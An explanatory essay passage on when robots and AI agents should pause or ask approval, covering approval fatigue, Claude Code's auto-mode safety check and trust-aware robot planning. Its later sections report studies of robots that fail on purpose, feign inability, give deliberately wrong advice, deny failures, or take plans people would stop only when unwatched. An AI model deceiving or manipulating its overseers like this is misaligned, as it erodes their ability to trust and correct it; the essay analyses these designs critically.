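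### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is worthwhile if the errors it helps people catch would have cost more than the pause itself. As a rule:

p × g × L > t + n × c

Here p is the chance that the robot is about to make an error, g is how much the pause raises the chance that someone catches it, and L is the loss if nobody does. On the other side, t is the length of the pause, n is the number of needless interventions the pause adds per action, and c is the loss from each one.

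Suppose, for illustration, that the robot pauses for 4 seconds, and that cleaning up a dropped egg and starting again takes 300 seconds. Suppose also that the pause raises the cook's chance of catching an error by 40 percentage points but adds five needless interventions per 100 actions, each taking 20 seconds.

| Seconds per action | Robot errs 5% of the time | Robot errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
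| Saved by catching errors | 0.05 × 0.4 × 300 = 6 | 0.02 × 0.4 × 300 = 2.4 |
| Spent on pauses and needless interventions | 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 | 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 5 |
| Net gain | 1 | −2.6 |

The break-even error rate is about 4.2%. If the cook also loses 2 seconds after each pause finding their place in the recipe again, the rate rises to 5.8%.

Robots should therefore pause selectively. Suppose a robot drops 11% of wet eggs and 1% of dry ones, and one egg in ten is wet, so it drops 2% overall. Compared with never pausing, pausing before every egg wastes 260 seconds per 100 eggs, while pausing only before the wet ones saves 82 seconds.

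The rule treats g, the extra chance of catching an error, as fixed, but people may stop paying attention to a pause they have seen many times. If g falls from 40 percentage points to 10, the break-even error rate in the first example rises from 4.2% to 16.7%. Needless pauses can therefore make the useful ones less effective.

### Making people think first

A pause helps only if people use it, so some designers add a cognitive forcing function, which requires people to do something before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system recommended and explained a replacement, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds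 for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw it immediately.

The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thinking clearly reduced overreliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. With a quarter of the advice wrong, these figures imply that after right advice people chose correctly about 72% of the time when it came at once and 67% with forced thinking. Forced thinking raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the advice was right. Right advice was three times as common, so the losses from intervening needlessly cancelled most of the benefit.

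A 30-second wait that leaves overall accuracy unchanged is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. That is unlikely when someone is choosing a side dish, but it may be true in medicine, where a wrong treatment can be worse than a delayed one.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who reported more trust in the AI relied on it more when it was wrong, but not significantly more when it was right. The designs were less helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, so a forced pause may be least useful to users who tend to skip it.

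Later experiments have had mixed results. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. An AI system that was right 92.5% of the time advised them. When people could ask for its advice, they asked on 27% of trials and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it. When they asked for advice, they tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

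In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, not significantly different from their accuracy with immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than with immediate advice. In about a quarter of those cases they had made the same mistake as the AI, so nothing prompted them to reconsider. The comparison for wrong predictions is uncertain because each person saw only three of them per condition.

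This design interrupted people with advice on only about 15% of trials, because they usually agreed with the AI. If accuracy is the same either way, reading less advice is a clear advantage, although people have to answer a second time whenever they disagree.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied forced thinking to writing tasks. An AI system gave 214 people a plan and a draft, and three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

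According to the abstract, identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". It did better than the what-if questions (p = 0.008 after correction), but no design significantly beat the control group. In a second analysis, which adjusted for people's traits, the assumptions group had the lowest accuracy instead of the highest. Drafts with errors also appeared easier to judge than drafts without them, the opposite of the raw results, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. The forcing designs did not detectably increase overall workload.

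*To Trust or to Think* shows that forcing people to think can reduce overreliance on AI, but not that it usually does. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three designs meant to force thinking failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions work in which such designs made automation bias worse, and also mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

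### Accuracy against time

The drawback of a pause is easiest to see when people are short of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. The best medicine scored 1 point, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, half of them with timers on the screen. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others had to give their own answer before seeing it.

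| | Average score | Seconds per question | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timers, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timers, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timers, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Answering first added almost no time when there were no timers. With timers, it reduced overreliance but added 14 seconds per question, and the small difference in scores was not significant.

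At these averages, someone who sees the advice first takes 41 seconds per question, and so treats about 29 aliens in a full 20-minute shift and scores 21.7 points. Someone who answers first treats about 22 and scores 16.6. The faster worker also misses more points, 7.6 compared with 5.2. Answering first is better only if the harm from each missed point is more than about twice the value of a point scored. A hospital might reasonably set the harm that high, but a warehouse sorting parcels might not.

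Slowing down only some people worked better. Another group received a random mixture of immediate advice, advice after their own answer, and no advice. Among the half of participants who relied most on bad advice, answering before seeing the advice raised scores on hard questions under time pressure from 55% to 70%. On easy questions, it slowed them down without making them more accurate. The other half had similar scores either way on hard questions and were faster with immediate advice.

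Swaroop and colleagues found these differences in an exploratory analysis, so they need confirming. But a system could plausibly use them, because people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. It could give advice immediately at first, then slow down the people who accept its mistakes, provided it later gets feedback on which answers were wrong.

### When more information saves time

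Explanations also take time to read, but they can save more time than they take. The abstract of *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) mentions earlier research in which more information about an automated system improved performance but also increased workload and slowed responses. In the paper's own experiment, performance improved without either drawback.

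In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) even found that extra information made people faster. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, using automated advice that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as weather, it had considered. With that display, students also made more accurate decisions and reported less workload, presumably because it did some of the arithmetic for them.

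About half the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this had no overall benefit. When the system was only "somewhat" confident, students took longer and rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more right advice. The reconnaissance robot's confidence statements had worked much better, perhaps because they gave a percentage instead of one of two labels.

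A system could let people decide when they need the fuller display. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, and people chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the screen showed that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The break-even rule suggests they should have considered both the difficulty and the size of the penalty. Letting them choose did not improve their decisions.

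In these experiments, the fuller display made decisions faster but not more accurate. But when the team combined all its studies of this task, it found gains in both speed and accuracy. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues likewise found in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that more information led to faster decisions and less workload.

Giving people more information to inspect may increase their workload. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), the most transparent version of a reconnaissance robot showed seven thermal images from inside the building along with its advice. A teammate might find a gunman in those images, but has to look through them. The researchers modeled trust and workload together so that a robot could vary how much it shows.

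*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* describes a trial in which 30 pharmacists checked medications. Showing the AI's uncertainty with its advice sped up their decisions and protected them against bad advice to approve a misfiled medication. Advice without the uncertainty slowed them down, and they were less accurate when that advice was wrong.

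### Agents that ask for permission

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many stop to ask the user a question or request approval. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 sessions and found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. Claude Code therefore seems somewhat selective about when it stops, though Anthropic acknowledges that some stops may be unnecessary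 or badly timed.

People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupted the actions that were going wrong. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

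People approve most of the approval requests they receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because a careful user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if those 97 were harmless.

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

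The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying attention to them. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers missed the danger even early on. The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes could not damage their own projects, and they might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic used the study to justify a product change, which is another reason to want a replication.

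*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

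*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work instead of trust. An agent that learned from past approvals to ask less often could therefore misread fatigue as trust.

Under the break-even rule, a routine request may offer too little protection to justify the time it takes. Suppose each request takes 5 seconds to answer, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If people catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, the requests are worthwhile only when the average loss from a dangerous action exceeds about 10 hours of work. If they catch 5%, the loss must exceed about 28 hours. Some accidents do cause a loss that large, but most of the commands an agent runs could not.

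### Fewer and better requests

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automatic check. The check lets routine actions through, and a second AI model assesses the rest. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

The engineering account reports a worse result, with the check missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the check is an improvement for people who skip approvals altogether, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through.

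The check has two stages. The first is fast and misses 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reviews everything the first has blocked, which cuts needless blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but raises misses to 17% of overeager ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, using only the first stage would add nearly 800 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it stopped. At 20 seconds each, those blocks would take more than four hours.

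A needless block is usually less disruptive than a needless question, because the agent can try a safer method without involving the user. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic check interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Some of its business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work.

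An agent can also ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but they do seem to read them. Users can still miss flaws in a plan they have read, as the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows, and an agent can depart from a plan after the user has approved it.

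### Speed as the default

One argument for speed is that most actions are harmless and easy to undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a user can undo an agent's bad file edit in ten seconds, even a short pause before every edit wastes time. Waiting also has drawbacks that the rule leaves out, such as people asking fewer follow-up questions after slow chatbot answers.

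The opposing view is that efficiency has to include the harm from errors nobody notices. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program). That is a benefit if the changes are good, but the count leaves out the hours someone later spends fixing bad ones. A company that tracks only speed will tend to remove too many checks, because people notice a pause at once but may not find an error until weeks later, in someone else's work.

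Slower work can also be better. Xu's drone covered slightly more ground on average when it slowed down at moments of low trust, though the difference was not significant. *Late but Valuable* (2026) gave a language model 2.1 seconds to answer. With reasoning switched on, fewer than half of its answers arrived in time, and the late ones were more valuable on average. This doesn't prove that reasoning improved them, because the model may reason longest where there is most to gain. Still, a strict deadline would have discarded the more valuable answers. This is a reason to give a machine time it can use, but not to add an artificial delay.

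Stopping makes the most sense when one error could cause a large loss and the person has a realistic chance of catching it. Errors in most of what a kitchen robot or a coding agent does are rare, minor and reversible, so speed is usually the better choice there. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Given how many testers approved a dangerous command, that review needs to involve more than clicking to approve.

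A designer can often judge how bad an error would be more easily than how likely it is. A robot may not detect that its grip is about to fail, but its designer knows that dropping a pan of hot oil is worse than dropping an egg. The designer can therefore make the robot pause before dangerous or irreversible actions without relying on it to judge its own ability correctly.

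## Robots that plan for their effect on trust

In trust-aware planning, a robot chooses its actions partly by predicting how each one will change a person's trust, and how that trust will affect what the person does next. This differs from a rule the designer sets in advance, such as pausing before every dangerous action. A kitchen robot might carry the wooden spoons before the eggs, because a cook who has watched it handle the spoons is less likely to stop it when it picks up an egg.

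### Inferring trust from interventions

A robot can estimate trust from how often its operator interrupts it, since it can't observe trust directly or give the operator a questionnaire after every task. Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha (2014), in *Adapting Autonomous Behavior Using an Inverse Trust Estimation*, scored each command as +1 if the operator let the robot finish and −1 if the operator interrupted. They multiplied each score by a weight between 0 and 1, so that an interruption after an injury would count for more than one after a slow drive, and added up the results.

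The simulated vehicle kept its driving style if the total reached 5 and tried another if the total fell to −5. It always settled on a speed of at least 3.5 meters per second when the operator wanted speed, and it always stayed at least 0.4 meters from obstacles when the operator wanted safety. The operators were also simulated, so the experiment shows that the method can find a preference, but not that interruptions reflect people's trust.

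A running total also doesn't predict what the operator will do next. For that, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The reconnaissance robot used it to plan without knowing whether a building was dangerous, and here the hidden part is the person's trust.

Suppose a trusting cook stops the robot 10% of the time and a wary cook stops it 60% of the time, and the robot starts by treating both kinds of cook as equally likely. If the cook stops it, the probability that the cook is trusting falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. If the cook lets it carry on, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. The robot then picks the action with the best expected score over the whole task. It may choose an action that adds little to the score right away if the cook's response will reveal how much they trust it,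 or if the action will change that trust.

### Bottles before the wine glass

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built such a planner, the trust-POMDP, after watching people stop a robot from moving a wine glass that it could have moved safely. In their task, a robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team scores as follows:

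| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Letting the robot try a bottle carries no risk of loss. Letting it try the glass produces a net gain on average only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, because at 75% the expected gain (0.75 × 3) equals the expected loss (0.25 × 9). For the can, the threshold is 67%.

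The planner needs to know how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. Chen and colleagues measured trust, θ, on a scale from 1 to 7 and modeled its change as

θₜ₊₁ ~ N(αₑθₜ + βₑ, σₑ²)

The next level of trust follows a normal distribution whose average depends on the current level. The subscript e stands for what just happened, such as the robot moving a bottle successfully or the person taking the glass. Each outcome has its own α, β and σ.

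The model of people's choices has two steps:

- bₜ = S(γⱼθₜ + ηⱼ)
- Pₜ = S(bₜ·r_S + (1 − bₜ)·r_F)

Here bₜ is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with object j, and Pₜ is the chance that they let it try. r_S and r_F are the scores for success and failure, and γ and η set how strongly trust affects the belief for each object. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

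To see why the order matters, suppose that γ is 0.6 and η is −1.4 for the glass. A person with a trust of 3 believes the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding, and the second step gives only a 14% chance that they let it try. At a trust of 6, the belief is 90% and the chance that they let it try is 86%.

Suppose each success moves average trust from θ to 0.7θ + 2.1. Starting from 3, trust rises to 4.2, 5.0 and 5.6 after the three bottles, and to 6.0 after the can. A robot that always succeeds would earn an average of about 0.4 points from the glass if the glass came first (3 × 0.14), and 2.6 if it came last (3 × 0.86). The bottles are a good place to start because even a wary person has little reason to interfere with them.

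Chen and colleagues estimated the real values from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while interventions left it the same or slightly lower. The evidence that trust improves predictions of people's choices was weaker. The model with trust had a log-likelihood (a measure of fit, where higher is better) of −153.4, versus −156.4 without it. That gain is small given that the model with trust had at least three more adjustable parameters.

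### What happened with people

Chen and colleagues tested the planner against a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Both robots always succeeded. One experiment used videos, and the other used a real robot with a stop button.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 201 | 20 |
| Gain in team score, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| p-value | 0.006 | 0.004 |
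| Reduction in intervention rate, can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in intervention rate, glass | 31% | 71% |

Each real-robot group had ten people, with one glass per person, so a 71% reduction must mean that two people took the glass from the trust-aware robot and seven took it from the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller online because some participants paid little attention and all of them watched the robot on video.

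Trust rose similarly in both groups. The planner did better because trust was already high when the robot reached for the glass. Early successes raised trust more than later ones. When Chen and colleagues added this effect to the model, the new plan had the robot move the can second instead of fourth.

The experiments are good evidence that the order of a robot's tasks affects whether people intervene. They can't show that trust became better calibrated or more discriminating, because every intervention was unnecessary and anything that discouraged people from intervening would have raised the score. They also didn't include a robot that always did the easy tasks first, which might have done just as well without estimating anyone's trust.

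### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then set the robot's chance of breaking the glass at 90%, so the person should now take over. If the robot can't fail deliberately, the planner has it reach for the glass first, while trust is still low enough for the person to step in.

The researchers next allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the score for moving a bottle to 0.3, down from 1. In the new plan, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person takes the can, the robot infers that trust is already low and soon moves on to the glass. If the person lets the robot continue, it infers that trust is high, fails deliberately with the bottles, and reaches for the glass last, by which point the person is likely to stop it.

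The scores explain why. If the person leaves the glass to the robot, the team can expect 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points. By dropping three bottles, the robot gives up at most 0.9 points. The staged failures are worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points less likely to leave the glass to the robot. At the original score of 1 point per bottle, they would need to reduce that likelihood by at least 38 percentage points.

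Nobody tested this plan with people. In 10,000 simulated runs, it scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a plan that tried only to maximize trust. The difference is small (0.1 standard deviations). It's also unclear how much the staged failures helped, because the two plans differed in other ways and Chen and colleagues give no score for a robot with the same goal that couldn't fail on purpose.

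The closest test with human participants may be Jelínek and Fischer's guessing game, in which a robot's deliberate meanness mainly damaged moral trust. The comparison is loose because a staged failure needs to lower trust in the robot's ability instead.

### Expected plans first, cheaper plans later

A capable robot can also lose trust by doing something sensible that looks wrong. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mars rover that can carry soil, rock and metal samples together. An astronaut who doesn't know this expects the rover to empty its store before collecting each new sample, and may stop the rover if it skips that step.

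Their planner chooses between the plan that the person expects and the cheapest plan that works. Trust has several levels, and the robot finds out the current one by asking, so this planner doesn't treat trust as hidden. At level i, the person watches the robot with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. The rules are:

- After an expected plan, trust rises one level.
- After an unexpected plan that nobody watched, trust also rises one level, because the person sees only that the robot finished.
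- After an unexpected plan that the person watched, trust either stays the same or falls one level. The stranger the plan looks, the more likely it is to fall.

The average cost of a plan the person doesn't expect is (1 − ω)·C + ω·C_w, where ω is the probability that the person watches, C is the plan's cost if they don't watch, and C_w is its cost if they do, including the penalty for being stopped. Suppose the expected plan costs 12, and the unexpected one costs 6 if nobody watches or 30 if the person watches and stops it. Zahedi and colleagues estimated from participants' behavior that people watch 72% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23% at the highest. The unexpected plan would then cost 23.3 on average at the lowest level and 11.5 at the highest, slightly less than the expected plan.

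In an experiment, 79 people supervised a robot for ten rounds, using a map that differed from the robot's. In each round, they could watch the robot or earn extra points by labeling images. The trust-aware robot took the route people expected at the two lower trust levels and the more efficient route at the two higher ones. By the last round, trust in it averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for a robot that always took the efficient route and 0.55 for one that chose at random. Trust rose somewhat faster in a robot that always took the expected route, but the difference was not statistically significant.

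The trust-aware robot also had a far lower average total cost than the robot that always behaved as expected, at 156 against 3,170. Most of the difference comes from the fourth task, where the expected route cost 500 and the lower-cost route 19. In the other three tasks, the savings were 2, 6 and 9. The reported test statistic of 9.63 is too high for the reported averages and spreads, which imply about 3.2 at most, but the difference would still be significant.

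Calibration is the bigger problem, because the robot earns trust with plans that people understand, then uses it to carry out plans that they would stop if they were watching. This is harmless if the robot is right about the task, as the planner assumes. Zahedi and colleagues recognize that the robot may be wrong, and suggest adding a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build complete trust.

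The rover could also explain the shortcut. If it told the astronaut about its larger store, the astronaut would expect it to take the shortcut. The framework allows such explanations, but the experiment with the maps didn't give the robot that option.

### When to ask for help

In *When To Seek Help*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) let a robot avoid risky tasks honestly, by asking its human supervisor for help. The robot collected objects from simulated grocery shelves, and the supervisor could pick one up by remote control when asked or interrupt without being asked. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, which had obstacles in front of them. A success scored 3 points, a failure −4, a request for help 1 and an interruption 0.

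The researchers fitted a POMDP with two levels of trust, high and low, to data from 33 people. These are the estimates for hard objects:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the robot try | 94% | 43% |
| Trust is high after a success | 100% | 64% |
| Trust is high after a failure | 67% | 12% |
| Trust is high after a request for help | 100% | 13% |

The last figure suggests that asking for help can repair trust, possibly because the robot seems careful. But the figure's standard error is 17 percentage points, so the real effect could be zero. Success with an easy object never restored low trust, which seems to conflict with the strategy of moving bottles first. Perhaps easy successes reassure people who haven't yet seen the robot work, but not people who have lost trust in it.

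Under the computed policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. Considering only the immediate reward gives almost the same threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, it scores 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Interruptions lower that average to 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low. Asking always scores 1, so trying becomes better when the probability of high trust reaches 0.73. The robot therefore benefits from estimating trust, but planning for its later effect on trust seems to have changed little.

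Eighteen people then worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007), and people also reported more trust in the robot that asked. The comparison was fairly weak, since the researchers estimated that asking for help with a hard object would earn 1 point, nearly as much as trying it (1.02). A robot that asked for help with every hard object would have been a useful third condition.

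This policy also makes the robot stop asking for help with hard objects when the supervisor's trust is high, even though it is just as likely to fail with them. A supervisor who takes the lack of a request as a sign of confidence would be wrong. Requests for help are most useful for telling when the robot is likely to fail if they depend on the difficulty of the task, but this policy makes them depend on the supervisor's trust too.

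When a robot should ask for help can also depend on the supervisor's workload. In a follow-up study, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*) had people track a target as a second task while they supervised the robot. Under the computed policy, the robot asked for help when people were less engaged in tracking, but when they were more engaged, it asked only if their trust was low.

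### A robot that gains from distrust

All these planners depend on a model of what people do when they don't trust the robot. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compared two such models in simulation. In the disuse model, a person who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and decides alone. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

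Their task was a 15-site version of the earlier reconnaissance game, where the robot again advised a teammate about protective gear. Trust was α/(α + β), where α grew by 10 after correct advice and β by 20 after wrong advice. The person followed the robot with a probability equal to trust.

Suppose that α is 50 and β is 100, so trust is 33%, and the robot detects a threat. Under the reverse psychology model, honest advice gets the person to wear the gear 33% of the time, while telling them not to wear it works 67% of the time. If the threat is real, the bad advice counts as a failure and lowers trust to 50/170, or 29%, which makes the next piece of bad advice more likely to work. Guo and colleagues found that when trust is below about 50%, a robot planning only for the mission gives advice it expects to be wrong, which lowers trust further. Under the disuse model, the robot has no reason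 to do this because bad advice can't influence a person who ignores it.

To correct this, the researchers added a bonus for actions that raise trust:

reward = mission reward + λ(k), if the action raises trust at site k

The bonus λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)) starts at about 30 and falls to 0.04 at the last site. With this bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations, but the manipulation returned at the last site, where the bonus was too small to make honesty score higher.

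Honesty could also lower the mission score. With an accurate robot and a starting trust of 33%, the bonus lowered the average score from −768 to −833 but raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. When trust started at 67%, the bonus barely changed the score. Manipulation lowered the score if the robot had the wrong model of people. When simulated people ignored a robot they distrusted, a robot that expected them to do the opposite of what it recommended scored −809, compared with −711 for one that expected to be ignored.

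The researchers cite evidence of reverse psychology between people but didn't test whether it occurs between people and robots. Their result is best taken as a warning about rewards. The robot manipulated its teammate without being told to, because the mission score included no reward for honest advice.

A robot can also learn to feign inability when its goals differ from the person's. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a robot and a person set a table, and each prefers that the other carry the plates. The robot can carry two at a time but brings only one. A trusting person infers that carrying more is hard for the robot and fetches the next two. In the worked example, the table ends up with three plates instead of four, and the robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8 while the person's falls from 4 to 2.

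*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot that has failed to deliver medicine can respond with a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. A planner rewarded only for keeping trust high would deny the failure whenever its model predicted that doing so would reduce trust the least.

### When influence becomes manipulation

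Any robot that works in front of people influences their trust, so influencing trust can't be a problem in itself. A reasonable rule is that the robot's actions should give people true evidence about its ability, and should still have the same effect on trust if the robot disclosed why it was doing them.

| Act | True evidence about ability? | Effect after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Moving bottles before the glass | Yes for bottles, very little for the glass | Mostly survives |
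| Slowing down because the grip feels loose | Yes | Survives |
| Holding back a finished answer for nine seconds | No | The impression of effort should fade, but the time to think remains |
| Dropping a bottle on purpose | No, it is false evidence | Disappears |

Doing easy tasks first can win a robot more trust than those tasks justify. Suppose a robot moves 99% of bottles safely if it can also handle wine glasses, and 95% if it can't. If the two kinds of robot are equally likely at first, moving three bottles safely raises the chance that this one can handle glasses from 50% to only 53%. People who become willing to let it move a glass after watching it move three bottles are reading too much into what they saw. Chen and colleagues' robot deserved the extra trust because it could move the glass, but a robot that breaks half the glasses it touches could win trust the same way. It would be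 more honest for the robot to also tell people that glasses are harder to move than bottles.

A cook who learns that the robot slowed down because its grip was loose has more reason to watch it. Xu's vehicle slowed after its supervisor's trust fell. It is less clear that this slowdown gave the supervisor a reason to watch more closely, because the vehicle was partly responding to the supervisor's own behavior.

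Whether an artificial delay misleads users depends on its purpose. People tend to find a chatbot's replies more thoughtful after a longer wait, but that impression is unfounded if the answer was ready all along. A delay meant to give users time to think would still work if the chatbot said, "I'll show my answer in ten seconds so you can think of your own." Tan and colleagues accept that a delay caused by real computation needs little justification, but they want users to know about or control any timing that designers use to shape how people interpret an answer. They also worry that novices may trust slow answers too much while experts remain skeptical.

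A staged failure fails on both counts, even though it leads the person to the right decision about the glass. If the robot admitted, "I dropped that bottle on purpose because I usually break glasses," the person would learn everything they needed from the second half of the sentence, so the robot would not have needed to drop the bottle.

The rule doesn't catch everything. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a self-driving car that has to merge repeatedly in front of the same human driver. If the car is predictably polite, drivers learn not to let it in. The researchers' planner can make the car less predictable, so that drivers become cautious and yield. Thirty people drove against three versions in a simulator, with 20 merges each:

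| Median rating (1 to 7) | Predictable | Switches between the two | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The switching version got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one and kept slightly more of their trust. A driver who knew the car was deliberately unpredictable would still have good reason to yield, since the car really might not give way. Unpredictability could therefore pass both parts of the rule, even though it works by making people uneasy. The rule only tests for deception, so any objection to pressuring drivers has to be made separately.

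### Deception for a person's own good

The staged failure may prevent a worse one. Dropping a plastic bottle does no damage, but a broken wine glass can cut someone. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm can't speak, and that people may ignore a warning that conflicts with their experience. For example, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but those who had seen the system perform well for thousands of miles could disregard the advice. A failure that people see for themselves may be more persuasive than a warning.

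Losey and Sadigh make a similar case for assistive robots. People can come to depend too much on a robot's help, and a robot that does a little less than it could might encourage them to stay active. Tan and colleagues discuss the general idea as benevolent deception. They think whether it is ethical depends on the context, including whether a truthful alternative exists and how the deception affects trust in the long run.

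Truthful alternatives are easy to find for the wine glass. The arm could stop short of the glass and wait, turn on a warning light, or ask for help, as Mangalindan and colleagues' robot does. The trust-POMDP included none of these actions. Its robot had to reach for every object until the table was clear, so failing on purpose was one of the few ways it could get the person to step in. Designers should check whether they have left the honest option out of the model before they accept a deceptive plan as necessary.

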